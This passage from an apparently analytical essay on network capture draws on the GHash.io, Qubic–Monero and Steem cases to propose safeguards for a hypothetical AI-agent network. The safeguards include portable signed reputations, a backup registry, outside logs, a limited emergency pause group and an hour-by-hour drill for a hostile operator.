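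In July 2014, the mining pool GHash.io agreed to stay below 39.99% of Bitcoin's computing power and to ask miners to leave if it came close, as CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* reports. This was weak protection because the pool had just broken an earlier promise, as SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out. The miners' ability to leave mattered more, since miners who switch pools take their machines' computing power with them.

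### What Qubic claimed and what it did

Monero is a proof-of-work currency designed for private payments. In August 2025, Qubic, another blockchain project, directed its miners to Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Monero's blocks do not show which pool mined them, so outsiders could not easily check the claim.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. They combined records from computers on the Monero network, data that volunteers collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic released each week, which identify its past rewards. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed 50% in a few individual hours, but it never reached 51% over a full day or week.

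Qubic still caused disruption by holding back blocks, as selfish miners do. About 3,000 valid blocks ended up outside the main chain, and Monero's computers had to replace longer stretches of recent history than usual. Based on Lee and Kim's counts, Qubic lost 8.9% of its blocks this way, and other miners lost 3.9% of theirs. Part of that difference may exist only because observers watched Qubic more closely.

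Over its most active periods and the gaps between them, Qubic earned 4.0% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts this loss. Honest miners almost never sided with Qubic in a tie, and under the formula an attacker without their support needs more than a third of the mining power to profit. Qubic averaged 28% in its active periods. It may have wanted publicity rather than mining rewards, although its token fell 43% between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero's price fell 1%.

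Some volunteers joined Qubic's network, rebuilt some of the hidden blocks and sent them to Monero's computers before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, but the volunteers broke the first version of the encryption. Qubic then left transactions out of the data it shared with its miners, so nobody outside could rebuild a complete block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early releases changed the outcome.

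### What made recovery possible

Only Steem tests recovery from a completed takeover, but four conditions help to explain all three outcomes.

| Condition | Steem | GHash.io | Qubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members could see the problem | Yes, the blockchain recorded every vote | Yes, from the pool's share of blocks | Partly, thanks to volunteers |
| They could copy the records | Yes, and they did | Yes, but had no need | Yes, but had no need |
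| They could leave cheaply | Partly, since staked tokens took 13 weeks to release | Yes, by switching pools | Other miners had no need to leave |
| Someone could coordinate them | A respected member and a team of developers | Miners and pool operators, who met in July | Volunteers, with no built-in support |

Copying records is easier on a ledger than on most platforms. Hive already had copies of its users' accounts and posts when they arrived. By contrast, *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) examined users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. They could not take their followers and standing with them, which helps to explain why many never fully moved.

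### Why slashing may not help

Slashing means destroying the stake of rule-breakers, as Ethereum does with validators that vote twice. It requires evidence that any computer can check, and a dishonest contract review leaves no such evidence.

Slashing also fails if the captors hold the votes. Someone has to put the evidence into a block and others have to accept that block, but captors with enough stake can refuse. On Steem, the exchanges voted as the rules allowed, so there was no offence to punish. If the rules had forbidden those votes, the new witnesses could have changed the rules in minutes. Slashing would also have hurt the exchanges' customers, who owned the tokens.

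Members can still penalize an attacker by forking, since they choose which balances to copy. Hive effectively reduced Sun's purchased stake to zero on the new chain, though he kept it on the old one. Hive's treatment of the Korean users shows why a network should agree in advance which balances a fork may leave out, so that the decision isn't left to whoever writes the new software during the dispute.

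### Making an agent network easy to leave

An agent's reputation plays the role that a token balance plays on a ledger. Each agent should have its own cryptographic key, so that it can prove its identity without the registry. After every job, the buyer and the seller can sign a record of the task, the payment and the verdict, and each keep a copy. A new registry could then check the signatures and rebuild the agent's history. Fake ratings would also carry over, because a signature proves who signed a record but not whether the record is accurate.

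A second registry should be running before anyone needs it. It could copy the first one every day and handle perhaps 5% of searches, so that buyers' software already has its address. It needs a different owner, host and upgrade key, or one party could capture both.

Operators also need a replacement base model that they have tested on their own work. They should agree which operators will switch to which model, because if they all chose the same one, too many agents would depend on it. In the hypothetical network of 100 agents described earlier, 55 use the most popular model and 30 use the second. If all 55 switched to the second, it would run 85 agents. If the network instead had five models running 20 agents each and lost one, spreading the displaced agents evenly would leave the other four with 25 each, still below a one-third threshold.

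Monero's volunteers could no longer track Qubic once it began hiding data, so an agent network should not rely on its members to volunteer evidence. Its rules could require every operator to send votes, payments and rule changes to at least two outside log keepers. For private messages, operators could send only a hash and show the text to an auditor if a dispute arises. If an operator stops reporting, the others have an early warning.

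### Who may press the stop button

Members need time to work out what has happened, so someone has to be able to stop the damage first. A group of people from different organizations could have this authority. They can suspend the services the agents share, such as the registry, the payment program and vote counting, but they can't switch off agents on other people's computers.

This group may also become the easiest part of the network to capture, because an attacker would only have to bribe, threaten or deceive a few people whose names are public.

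Emergency powers have both stopped attacks and been used against members. A trusted party with the power to block proposals stopped five of the ten attacks that Pahari and colleagues reviewed, and Compound's members appointed such a party after an attack on Compound. On Steem, the witnesses' freeze held for eight days but gave Sun a reason to seize control. His witnesses then used the same kind of power to freeze and take members' tokens.

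An emergency group is worth having if an attacker who captured it could do little harm with its powers. It should be able to pause payments above a set size, new registrations and rule changes, but not to move money, edit records or expel anyone. Each pause should end automatically after three days unless the members vote to extend it. The group should need the members' consent for a second pause in the same month, or an attacker who controlled it could keep renewing the pause indefinitely.

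The designer has to decide how many of the group's nine members must agree to a pause. If four are enough, four corrupt members can cause a needless pause, but an attacker would have to silence six to prevent a necessary one. If the rule requires seven, three absences are enough to prevent a pause. A needless pause lasts at most three days, so four is the better threshold for pausing. Restarting early could require seven. Changes to the group's membership should take longer than a pause lasts, so that an attacker can't replace everyone overnight.

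If the captor already controls the members' votes, the pause can only give the others time to copy the records and leave the network.

### A drill: the largest operator turns hostile tonight

In the invented network, the largest operator runs 20 of the 100 agents and would need the second-largest operator's help to exceed the one-third limit. Decisions need 67 votes and 80 agents are still honest, so the network can keep working unless 14 or more of them drop out.

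This drill works only if the network delays every rule change by at least a day. The takeover of Steem took 44 minutes, too little time for most people to have joined a call.

**Within an hour**

- Two people from different organizations check the outside logs, since a false claim of a takeover could cause a panic.
- The emergency group pauses large payments, new registrations and rule changes.
- The second registry saves a signed copy of all records.
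- A coordinator warns the operators through a channel outside the network, where the hostile agents can't read or fake messages.

**Within a day**

- The coordinator publishes the evidence and asks the accused operator for a reply.
- Buyers send new jobs elsewhere and recheck recent work that the operator's agents did or judged, starting with the largest payments.
- The other operators replace any passwords, keys or tools they shared with it.
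- Developers prepare a fork in case the operator or an ally controls the upgrade key.

**Within a week**

- Members vote on whether to extend the pause, before it ends on the third day, and on whether to expel the operator.
- If the operator controls the vote, those who want to leave move to the second registry with the saved records.
- Before lifting the limit on large payments, members count the controllers again. Expelling the 20 agents leaves 80, which can survive 26 bad ones, but the next two operators run 27 between them. The network would still be two operators away from capture, so it needs new operators as well.
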